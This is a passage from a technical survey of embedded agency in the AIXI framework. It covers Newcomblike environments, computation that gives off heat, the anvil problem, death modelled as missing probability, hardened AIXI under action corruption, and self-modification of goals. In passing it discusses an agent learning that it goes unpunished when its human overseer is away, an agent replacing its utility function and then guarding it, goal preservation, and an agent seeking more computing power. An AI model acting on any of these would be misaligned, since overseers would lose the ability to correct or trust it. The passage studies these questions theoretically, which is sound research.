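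The framework excludes versions in which the reward depends on the probability with which the agent acts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give an example. The agent takes one box with probability $p$. The predictor knows $p$, and with that same probability it puts 10 points in the opaque box. The transparent box always holds 5 points. Whatever $p$ is, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking one. But the policy as a whole earns

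$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

on average, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. An agent that compares actions while it holds the environment fixed will take both boxes and earn 5 points instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues study standard learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an algorithm keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes meets this condition.

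Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, states AIXI's restriction as an equation. If $R$ is the reward and $X$ an action, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X)=p] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X)=q]$$

for all $p$ and $q$. The expected reward for taking $X$ is the same however likely the agent was to take it.

Without this restriction, no agent that is uncertain about its own choice can guarantee that it will choose well. Hoang's proof uses $n$ closed boxes and a predictor that knows what probability the agent gives to choosing each of them. The predictor puts the reward in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$. Such a box must exist because the probabilities add up to one. With ten boxes, the agent can work out which box holds the reward and still give at least 90% probability to choosing a different one. The theorem fails to cover AIXI only because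 AIXI's framework doesn't allow such a predictor. Hoang considers this exclusion unrealistic, because when an agent is part of the world, somebody else can analyze the agent.

Less exotic cases have the same structure. Bell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, while other drivers don't know which. The careful days would probably look better, with fewer accidents for a little extra travel time. But if people know cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, as journalists have reported drivers doing. Careful driving then takes much longer and loses some of its safety benefit. The experiment misses this because it measures the effect of a careful action, and the company would be deploying a careful policy. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly like this, since most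 of a car's surroundings respond only to what it does.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested standard agents in worlds of this kind. An ordinary environment computes the next percept, $\mu(h)$, from the history $h$. Their extended environments compute it from both the agent $\pi$ and the history, as $\mu(\pi, h)$, so they can simulate what the agent would do in other circumstances. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of turns, and the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, whatever the agent does, it gets −1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and +1 if it would not.

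An agent that always pushes averages $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four widely used learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24. Each push does earn a reward, and nothing in the agents' percepts connects their pushing with the losses on other turns.

One remedy is to compare whole policies and let the environment's response vary with the policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to one-box (take only the opaque box) and nothing otherwise. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ expects one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$.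 Raising $p$ therefore changes the expected payoff, per unit of $p$, by $10(2\alpha-1)$ dollars from the opaque box and $-1$ dollar from the transparent one. One-boxing is better if $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and in simulations the agent switched at that point. But the designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

### Thinking takes time and gives off heat

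AIXI's formula sets no limit on how long the agent may compute. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent built exactly to that formula would compute forever and never take its first action.

Limiting the agent's computation creates another problem. In the MIRI report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) considers a learner that, like AIXI*tl*, limits each program to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle. Suppose $l$ is 20 and $t$ is a million. Running all the programs takes about $2^{20}\cdot 10^6$, or a trillion, steps per cycle. Any world that computes this learner must perform at least that many steps, but each of the learner's hypotheses stops at a million. The learner therefore gives zero probability to any world that contains it. Raising the limits doesn't help, because the learner's own running time rises with them.

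This need not make the learner's predictions worse if each hypothesis takes the learner's actions as inputs, because the hypothesis then doesn't have to reproduce the learner's computation. It becomes a problem when percepts depend on that computation, for example because a second machine nearby runs the same program.

Soares's Heating Up game gives computation a direct physical effect. An agent faces a box of ten prizes, which is designed to release only one. Action P takes a single prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which is designed to take a great deal of computation. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes.

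| What the agent does | It stays cool | It overheats |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 |

Soares argues that no pairing of an agent and an environment in AIXI's framework represents this game. The environment receives the action X as a symbol, with no record of the computation that produced it. A clever agent's hardware determines whether it could compute X without overheating, but the framework doesn't describe that hardware.

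Alexander and colleagues' extended environments don't capture it either, even though they can simulate the agent. Their formal measure requires an environment to respond identically to any two programs that implement the same policy. The thermometer responds differently to a program that searches for the answer than to one that has it stored in memory, even if both always choose X.

Wyeth doesn't think the example is good. Real systems can only approximate AIXI. He argues that if an approximation controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn what those computations do to the world. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair to it, but it can still predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up. A reader of Soares's 2015 LessWrong post about the report had earlier suggested that the computer could have sensors for its own heat, which would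 make the temperature part of the observation.

The reply works if the agent can survive some overheating and learn from it. Everything a hot-running agent sees would fit an ordinary hypothesis in which X earns nothing, so the agent would sensibly settle for one prize. But it still couldn't represent that a cooler method of computing X would earn ten. An approximation could represent this only if its designers had made the choice of method one of its actions, a step the theory doesn't cover. Wyeth notes that the details depend on which part of the machine counts as the agent.

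He proposes a harder version, in which the heat makes the hardware carry out actions the agent didn't choose. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its future actions and never predicts them. The anvil problem, in which an agent fails to see that a falling anvil could destroy it, also concerns damage to hardware. Wyeth classes the corruption of an agent's code under side channels, which are routes of influence other than actions and percepts. He thinks a theory of agents with unlimited computation can deal with those.

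Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so a theory of that agent can't explain when a weaker agent should use them. He tried to design a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but gave up because AIXI was too powerful for the problem to remain interesting. Even how an unlimited agent should act inside a world may have no definite answer. Every agent in a limited universe is also limited, and if the computing power of both the agent and the universe grows without bound, the result may depend on which grows faster.

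Another approach is to penalize the agent for computing. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) is a research proposal that puts explicit budgets for observation, action, computation and memory into a single objective. The agent would then weigh energy and delay against better prediction and control. In the Heating Up game, such a penalty would discourage the agent from computing X, but the agent would make the right choice only if the designers had set the penalty for heat correctly.

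### Agents that the world computes

Orseau and Ring drop the separation between agent and world altogether. They start from bounded optimality, a standard Stuart Russell proposed in 1995, under which the best program is the one that performs best on a particular machine. If the program hasn't finished its calculation when an action is due, the machine sends a default action. This standard takes computation time into account, but it still places the machine outside the environment.

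A first step toward placing the agent inside the world is to store its code and memory in the environment, so that the environment can read and rewrite them. A separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent. Even then, no reinforcement learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while always giving every other agent 1.

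Their second step is to let the environment do the computing as well. The result is what they call a space-time-embedded agent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the bit string, up to some maximum length, that the programmers write at the start. At each later time $t$, $\pi_t$ is the contents of the agent's part of the world. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of the next contents given the earlier ones, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount.

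This formula takes a single maximum, over the initial program, whereas AIXI's takes one in every cycle. One is enough because the world then computes everything that happens, including the agent's decisions. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a real choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The formula needs no separate time limit, since the world determines how much the agent can compute. It can also describe the Heating Up game, because $\rho$ can cover heat too.

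Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbors. The programmers fill a square of cells with the initial program. A pattern inside it is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. The program doesn't have to represent this utility function. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about gliders to avoid them.

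The model's generality has drawbacks. If $u$ instead counted the live cells on the whole grid, which Orseau and Ring allow, the best initial program might be a pattern that multiplies cells and never learns anything. Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the world, so the model doesn't explain how an agent inside the world could form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring concede that they have very little insight into $\rho$, and that hiding the interaction loop makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Their equation states the programmers' problem exactly but is much less help in solving it than AIXI's formula, which at least specifies how the agent learns and plans.

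*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds some of the missing structure. Its agents are also programs that the world computes, but the world must be able to run any algorithm and must be local, meaning that each small part changes according to its immediate surroundings. The Game of Life meets both conditions. An agent is a finite machine inside such a world, with input cells, output cells and an internal state.

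In such a world, an agent may or may not have fixed channels. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if only the input cells can affect the agent's internal state over some number of steps $k$, the usual interaction loop describes the agent exactly. The agent then has a policy, and the rest of the world is an environment with a hidden state. The condition gets harder to meet as $k$ grows. In the Game of Life, a cell's state one step ahead depends on its 8 neighbors, and two steps ahead on the 24 cells around it. An agent that takes more steps over each decision must therefore be shielded from a wider area.

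Unlimited computation is impossible for any agent in this model. Its internal state is finite, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce, and the world always has more capacity than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore look for a goal that an agent of any size can keep pursuing. They call it interactivity:

$$K(\text{future behavior}) - K(\text{future behavior} \mid \text{past behavior})$$

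Interactivity is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but its past makes that behavior much easier to describe. If complexity is estimated from prediction errors, an agent that stops learning achieves less interactivity than it could. In experiments with neural networks that observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones sustained it at a higher level. Interactivity collapsed in networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. The goal measures how well an agent keeps adapting, but not whether it does anything its designers want.

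### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of intelligent software repeats Descartes's separation of mind and body, a mistake he calls computational dualism. The success of a program $f_1$ depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_2$ is the interpreter that runs it and $f_3$ is the world in which it acts. The same program behaves differently on a different interpreter, so a claim that the program alone is optimal has no objective meaning. Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of universal machine.

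The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the universal machine determines how much prior weight each hypothesis gets. Two physical computers that correctly run the same AIXI approximation give the same weights to the same hypotheses, even if their chips differ. Bennett presents the three functions as an informal analogy. The Heating Up game better illustrates his point about hardware, because two computers could run the same program in it and only the one that stayed cool would win the prizes.

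Bennett's alternative begins with the states of the environment and treats a program as the set of states in which it is true. Cognition takes place in an abstraction layer, a finite vocabulary of such programs, which might describe everything that one particular computer can do. Bennett prefers the weakest policy that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out as little else as possible, whereas AIXI prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits. He reports a proof that no other preference lets an agent learn from fewer examples.

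Bennett's proof assumes a fixed abstraction layer and treats all tasks as equally likely. He defends the equal weighting by arguing that anything else would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But a different vocabulary produces a different set of tasks to weight equally, so his bound depends on a choice of description, as AIXI's optimality does.

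## Damage to the agent's own hardware

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will keep computing, so a physical version of AIXI might fail to protect the machine it runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, pointed out this difficulty, now known as the anvil problem. According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, he predicted that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would eventually let an anvil fall on themselves out of curiosity.

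Each of AIXI's hypotheses predicts percepts from actions. For the moment after an anvil lands on AIXI's hardware, one hypothesis may predict a black camera image and another an unchanged view of the lab. In both cases, AIXI plans to keep picking the best action, and it has no hypothesis under which the anvil changes how it reasons.

Rob Bensinger develops the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and an imaginary defender of the model. He thinks AIXI's expectations about the anvil would depend on its past observations. If it has only seen a lab, it will probably expect to keep seeing the lab. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone.

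Hutter has always insisted, in conversations with Wyeth, that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people have long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, which deters a child from harmful acts long before the child understands them. People who can't feel pain do injure themselves badly, for example by walking on a damaged foot until it becomes infected. Designers could give AIXI something similar to pain by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect strain or heat, and AIXI would not need to know what its body is.

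Bensinger doubts that punishment is enough, partly because some dangers give no warning. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, so its designers can't simply punish it for approaching one, and a single wrong step destroys it. If AIXI suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom, a small punishment won't stop it from jumping. The expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn. If a person delivers the punishments, AIXI learns which dangers that person recognizes, and may find out that it isn't punished when the person is away. Punishment triggered by built-in sensors would avoid this last problem, but it doesn't help with a danger that destroys the agent on first contact.

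None of this proves that AIXI would destroy itself. It shows that nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees that it would protect itself.

### Death as missing probability

Bensinger's dialogue treats the end of experience as something that designers would have to add to AIXI's hypotheses. The standard model already includes it, because some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the missing probability is

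$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets this as the chance of dying in the current cycle and treats death as a reward of 0 forever. The result depends slightly on which value formula is used. Hutter's original one-line formula leaves out any program that stalls before the last cycle, including the rewards it gave before stalling. The recursive formula, used in later work, counts those rewards.

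AIXI can represent its own death, but it would still not expect an anvil to cause it. Bensinger points out that a program that stops at a particular event is longer than one that produces the same percepts and then carries on. Suppose a rule that ends the percepts when an anvil hits the computer adds 10 bits. The odds are then 1024 to 1 against the rule, and they stay there until the anvil falls, because both programs predict the same percepts up to that point. AIXI would expect dropping the anvil to lose it only about a thousandth of its future reward, and might do it if it expected to learn something worth more. Bensinger compares this to a person who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast but has little reason to think that the next attempt will end the universe.

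Death always counts as 0, so whether an agent prefers it depends on the range of the other rewards. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each. Living gives a total of 5, so the agent chooses to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step gives a reward of −0.5 and living gives a total of −5. Death still counts as 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

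In a world where percepts never stop, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of all policies by the same amount and changes no decision. If percepts stop when the agent dies, the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive, so it can change decisions. It again changes none if the designers add an explicit death state and subtract 1 from its reward too. Ten steps of death are then worth −10, which is worse than living.

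*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some available action has positive value. The paper also proves that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The paper tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Unlike earlier "tripwire" proposals, this one doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. But a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and the paper describes giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself as a significant design challenge. The device also works only if the agent expects its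 percepts to end when its hardware is destroyed, and the anvil problem is a reason to doubt that it would.

### What survival teaches the agent

The longer AIXI survives, the less it expects to die. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of dying in every cycle in the true environment. AIXI also considers a safe version of this environment, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops producing them. Surviving a cycle is only 0.9 times as probable in the true environment as in the safe one, so each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds it gives the true environment by 0.9. If those odds start at 1 to 1, they are about 1 to 100 after 44 cycles. The agent's actual chance of surviving that long is only about 1%.

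Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle goes to zero along any history in which it keeps surviving, however high the real risk is.

This applies only to risks the agent takes. Suppose it can walk along a cliff, which is safe, or jump, which is fatal. If it never jumps, the versions of the world where jumping is fatal and where it is safe predict the same percepts for everything it does, so their relative odds don't change. The agent becomes sure that it will go on living, but it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

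Bensinger's imaginary defender proposes to teach AIXI about its hardware through many small, barely safe modifications. For example, a trainer might hold a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. On the death reading, AIXI would also take each modification it survives as evidence that modifications don't kill. It would continue to avoid the anvil only if its hypotheses distinguished severe damage from the mild damage it had experienced.

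### Ignorance instead of death

A program can also stop producing percepts for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a calculation that never finishes. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they suggest interpreting it as ignorance instead.

On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a family of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set. Each member assigns the missing probability to possible futures in a different way. The Choquet integral gives a policy its lowest expected utility under any member of the family, so the agent plans for the worst case. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever. The standard formula treats death the same way, so the two readings usually agree.

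They differ in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. Button 1 always gives 1 point. Button 2 gives 2 points half the time, and otherwise it produces no percept and the interaction ends. No other rewards are possible. The agent discounts successive rewards by factors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always pressing 1 | Value of always pressing 2 |
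|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 from then on | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignored, with the other probabilities scaled up to total one | 1 | 2 |

If missing probability means death, the agent should press button 1. If it means ignorance, button 2 is better, because the worst that can follow is 1 point per cycle, the environment's lowest reward. Someone who knows that missing probability means death would consider pressing button 2 a fatal mistake.

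The worst-case agent is less sensitive to the scale of rewards. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the worst case gets worse by the same amount. In the ten-step example, where rewards originally ranged from 0 to 1, the unknown future after the deadly action now counts as −10, so the agent prefers to live, which is worth −5.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism. One alternative is to ignore the programs that make no prediction and scale up the probabilities from the others, as Solomonoff proposed for sequence prediction. An agent that did this would never expect its percepts to end. AIXI's caution about its own destruction therefore depends partly on how its designers handle programs that make no prediction, and they might choose a method for purely mathematical reasons.

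### When the world changes the agent's actions

Damage that does not end the agent's percepts may still cause action corruption, in which the world replaces the action the agent chose with another. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

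Suppose the robot earns 1 point per cycle for sweeping the corridor. In the radioactive room, it earns 4 points for lifting a barrel and loses 10 for dropping one. Radiation makes the robot drop the barrel in half of its attempts, so each attempt loses 3 points on average, and the robot should stay in the corridor.

Whether AIXI learns this depends on which actions its history contains. If the history contains the actions AIXI chose, AIXI can learn that lifting fails half the time, like any other fact. If it contains the actions the robot carried out, AIXI finds that lifting always earned 4 points and dropping always lost 10. Nothing in that history shows that AIXI had chosen to lift when the robot dropped the barrels, so AIXI concludes that it should go in and lift.

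AIXI's definition doesn't settle what it should do after a history in which it dropped a barrel, because the definition picks out the best policy from the start, and that policy would never have dropped one. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before noticing that they were filling this gap differently.

Their solution is a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. It disregards the actions in its history and keeps only the percepts. At every step, it works out from the beginning what AIXI would have done:

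$$a^*_t(e) = \pi\big(a^*_1(e)\,e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1}(e)\,e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and $a^*_t(e)$ is the action it would have chosen in cycle $t$ after the percepts received so far. The variant acts as AIXI would if it had taken those actions.

| Action chosen | Action carried out | Reward | What AIXI learns from | What hardened AIXI learns from |
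|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift | lift | 4 | lift, 4 | lift, 4 |
| lift | drop | −10 | drop, −10 | lift, −10 |

Hardened AIXI finds that trying to lift a barrel sometimes costs 10 points, and it can learn to stay out of the room.

Wyeth proved a theorem that makes this precise. Let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $f$ give the probability of each action being carried out, given the action chosen and the history so far. Let $\mu_f$ be an imaginary environment that applies $f$ to every action it receives and then responds as $\mu$ would. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy of hardened AIXI, and $f\circ\hat\pi$ is that policy after corruption, then for every sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$

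$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\hat\pi}(a'e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*(e)\,e_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI, with its actions corrupted, receives these percepts in the real environment. The sum covers all the action sequences $a'$ it might have carried out. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI, with no corruption, receives the same percepts in the imaginary environment. Because these probabilities are equal, both agents earn the same expected reward.

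The proof starts from AIXI's policy being deterministic, which means that the percepts determine every action hardened AIXI chooses. At each step, $f$ has some probability of turning the chosen action into the one carried out, and $\mu$ has some probability of responding with the next percept. The probability of a sequence of percepts is the product of these probabilities over all steps, summed over the possible actions carried out. This sum is the definition of $\mu_f$.

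In the robot's case, $\mu_f$ is a world where lifting fails half the time. More generally, if the environment and the corruption are both computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class. Hardened AIXI therefore handles corruption as well as AIXI handles any other unfamiliar world, and it can fail for the same reasons, such as a bad prior or too little exploration.

Wyeth's argument about anvils is informal and not part of the theorem. Before the engineers give the agent powerful limbs, they let it learn about physics, and they interfere with its hardware in harmless ways. The agent observes that its actions go wrong when something disturbs its circuits, so it gives more weight to hypotheses that explain this by the physics of the circuits. Under those hypotheses, crushing the computer would probably corrupt the agent's actions forever and perhaps end its reward. The agent then has a strong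 reason to keep the anvil away from its computer, even though it still can't represent its own choices as products of that computer.

This argument assumes that the agent will generalize from mild damage to total destruction, which is plausible for a learner that favors simple explanations but is not part of the proof. It also assumes that the damage leaves the agent's percepts and its recomputation intact. In Bensinger's dialogue, one objection to training AIXI by tampering with its hardware is that the tampering might erase AIXI's memory of it. Hardened AIXI does not solve this problem, because it reconstructs its past from the percepts it remembers. If radiation changed those memories, the theorem would no longer apply.

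A real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices, which creates a further problem. With more computing power, it might recompute its past choices, find better actions than the ones it took, and treat the old ones as corrupted. Wyeth thinks some approximations might seek more computing power because they conclude that it reduces corruption, but he hasn't been able to prove this. His later self-reflective AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, handles many cases of corruption without recomputing anything.

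### Changes to the agent's goal

Damage or reprogramming can also change what an agent tries to achieve. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model this by giving every action two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The part $\check a_t$ affects the world, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow in the next cycle. An agent that selects its current policy again leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next utility function instead of its next policy. The model covers accidents as well as deliberate edits. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy.

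Another of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its only remaining goal would then be to stop anyone from changing the function back.

Suppose ten games remain and a win is worth 1 point. The agent expects to win half of the games if it tries, but after typing the command it would stop trying and win none. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future.

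| How the agent values the future | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| By its present utility function, assuming that it will keep its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| By its present utility function, foreseeing that its policy will change | 5 | 0 |

An agent that adopts the standards of its future self types the command. AIXI assumes that it will always follow its present policy, so it would expect to go on winning half its games and would be indifferent to the change. Because it has no reason to protect its goal, a bonus of a tenth of a point would be enough to make it type the command. An agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present goal refuses to type it.

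Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them with its current utility function. This qualifies Steve Omohundro's influential 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. An intelligent agent may not do so if its value function doesn't account for self-modification.

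Bill Hibbard had already proved a version of Omohundro's claim. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value by its present standards will never do so. At least one optimal policy therefore leaves the agent unmodified, but another optimal policy might still modify it. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by defining value functions for which every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying along the history it produces. Such a policy can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same decisions. Designers therefore don't have to punish all self-modification and risk discouraging useful improvements.

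The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, so the guarantee also covers agents with fewer opportunities. But it assumes that percepts don't depend on the modifications, which rules out a world where people read the agent's code and react to it. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The chess agent has to know that the command would make it stop trying, and the rover has to know what a rock would do to its computer. An agent facing an anvil for the first time doesn't know what the anvil would do to it. To learn this, it would need to form beliefs about its own future actions and revise them from experience, but AIXI only plans its actions.

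## Agents that also predict their own actions

The most direct way to give AIXI beliefs about its own actions is to treat them as data, like its percepts. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the joint sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so each hypothesis must account for both actions and percepts. Wyeth was once convinced that this solved the problem, while most researchers in the field assumed it would fail. He could find no solid proof either way, so he and Hutter examined the agent.

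### Two update rules

AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities only for percepts, so after action $a$ and percept $e$ the weight of each hypothesis $\nu$ changes by one factor:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\cdot\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}$$

Joint AIXI's hypotheses also give a probability for each action, which adds a second factor:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\cdot\frac{\nu(a\mid h)}{\xi_U(a\mid h)}\cdot\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi_U(e\mid ha)}$$

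Here $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over joint sequences. The new factor gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned a high probability to the agent's own action, so the action becomes evidence about the world.

The toxoplasmosis problem, a test case used by Everitt and colleagues, shows the effect. A parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 50% probability to having the parasite, pets a kitten, and then gets a stomach ache.

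| Symbol | Probability if infected | Probability if healthy | AIXI's odds of infection | Joint AIXI's odds of infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Action: pet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Percept: stomach ache | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

An action is evidence about the rest of the world only if some hypotheses link the two. If every hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment, and its prior weight is the policy's weight times the environment's weight, then the action changes only the weights of the policies. Wyeth and Hutter show that such a prior is equivalent to AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor.

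*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses joint hypotheses, which it calls universes. The mixture of universes gives the agent a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts its next percept. One reason for this design is that other agents in the same universe may be forming beliefs about this agent.

### Actions as evidence and as causes

The same difference separates evidential from causal decision theory. Let $s$ be a hidden state, such as whether the agent has the parasite. The two theories predict the result of an action $a$ as follows:

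$$\text{evidential:}\ \sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal:}\ \sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

Suppose petting the kitten is worth 1 point and having the parasite is worth −10. With the probabilities above, the evidential agent expects $1 - 0.8\cdot 10 = -7$ points if it pets the kitten and $-0.2\cdot 10 = -2$ if it doesn't, so it refuses. The causal agent keeps the probability of infection at ½ in both cases. It expects −4 points from petting and −5 from refusing, so it pets the kitten.

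Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agent ends up with. By this standard, the causal agent does better here, because refusing to pet a kitten doesn't cure anyone. The evidential agent does better in Newcomb's problem, because it takes one box and usually gets the million. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

An agent that acts repeatedly also has to settle which of its actions count as evidence when it predicts the next percept.

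| Agent | What it treats as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| AIXI | past percepts |
| Sequential causal | past percepts and past actions |
| Action-evidential | the same, plus the action it is about to take |
| Policy-evidential | the same, plus what it would do in every later situation |

Joint AIXI is action-evidential. To see how this differs from the policy-evidential rule, suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears. A policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would refuse to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't have that evidence yet, so it pays for the test.

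Both evidential agents can also turn down free information. If they are allowed to look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, they decline, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The causal agent has a different weakness. Before the prediction is made, it would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes.

The evidential rule is easier to combine with a universal prior because it needs only the probabilities of actions and percepts. The causal rule also requires someone to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which is chance, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding this. But the evidential rule requires every action to have positive probability, since an agent can't condition on something it considers impossible. The universal prior meets this requirement for every finite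 history. Wyeth leaves open what happens when an agent reads its own source code and the probability of some actions falls very close to zero.

### An environment that only copies

Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple environment to test whether joint AIXI can learn. The action is 0 or 1, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action.

AIXI learns this easily because, whatever the actions, the true program keeps the total probability of the true percepts at or above a fixed limit ($2^{-10}$ for a 10-bit program).

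Joint AIXI's mixture has no such limit. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the true percepts goes to zero. Along such a sequence, the probability it gives to the next percept infinitely often falls below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such cycles would bring the total probability below 0.00003.

The missing probability goes mainly to hypotheses on which no percept arrives at all. The proof comes from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, who studied sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. They first build a string that the universal prior expects to end:

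1. Choose a number $n$ and start with the empty string.
2. Approximate the prior from below until one of the two possible next bits has weight above $2^{-n}$.
3. Add the other bit to the string and return to step 2.

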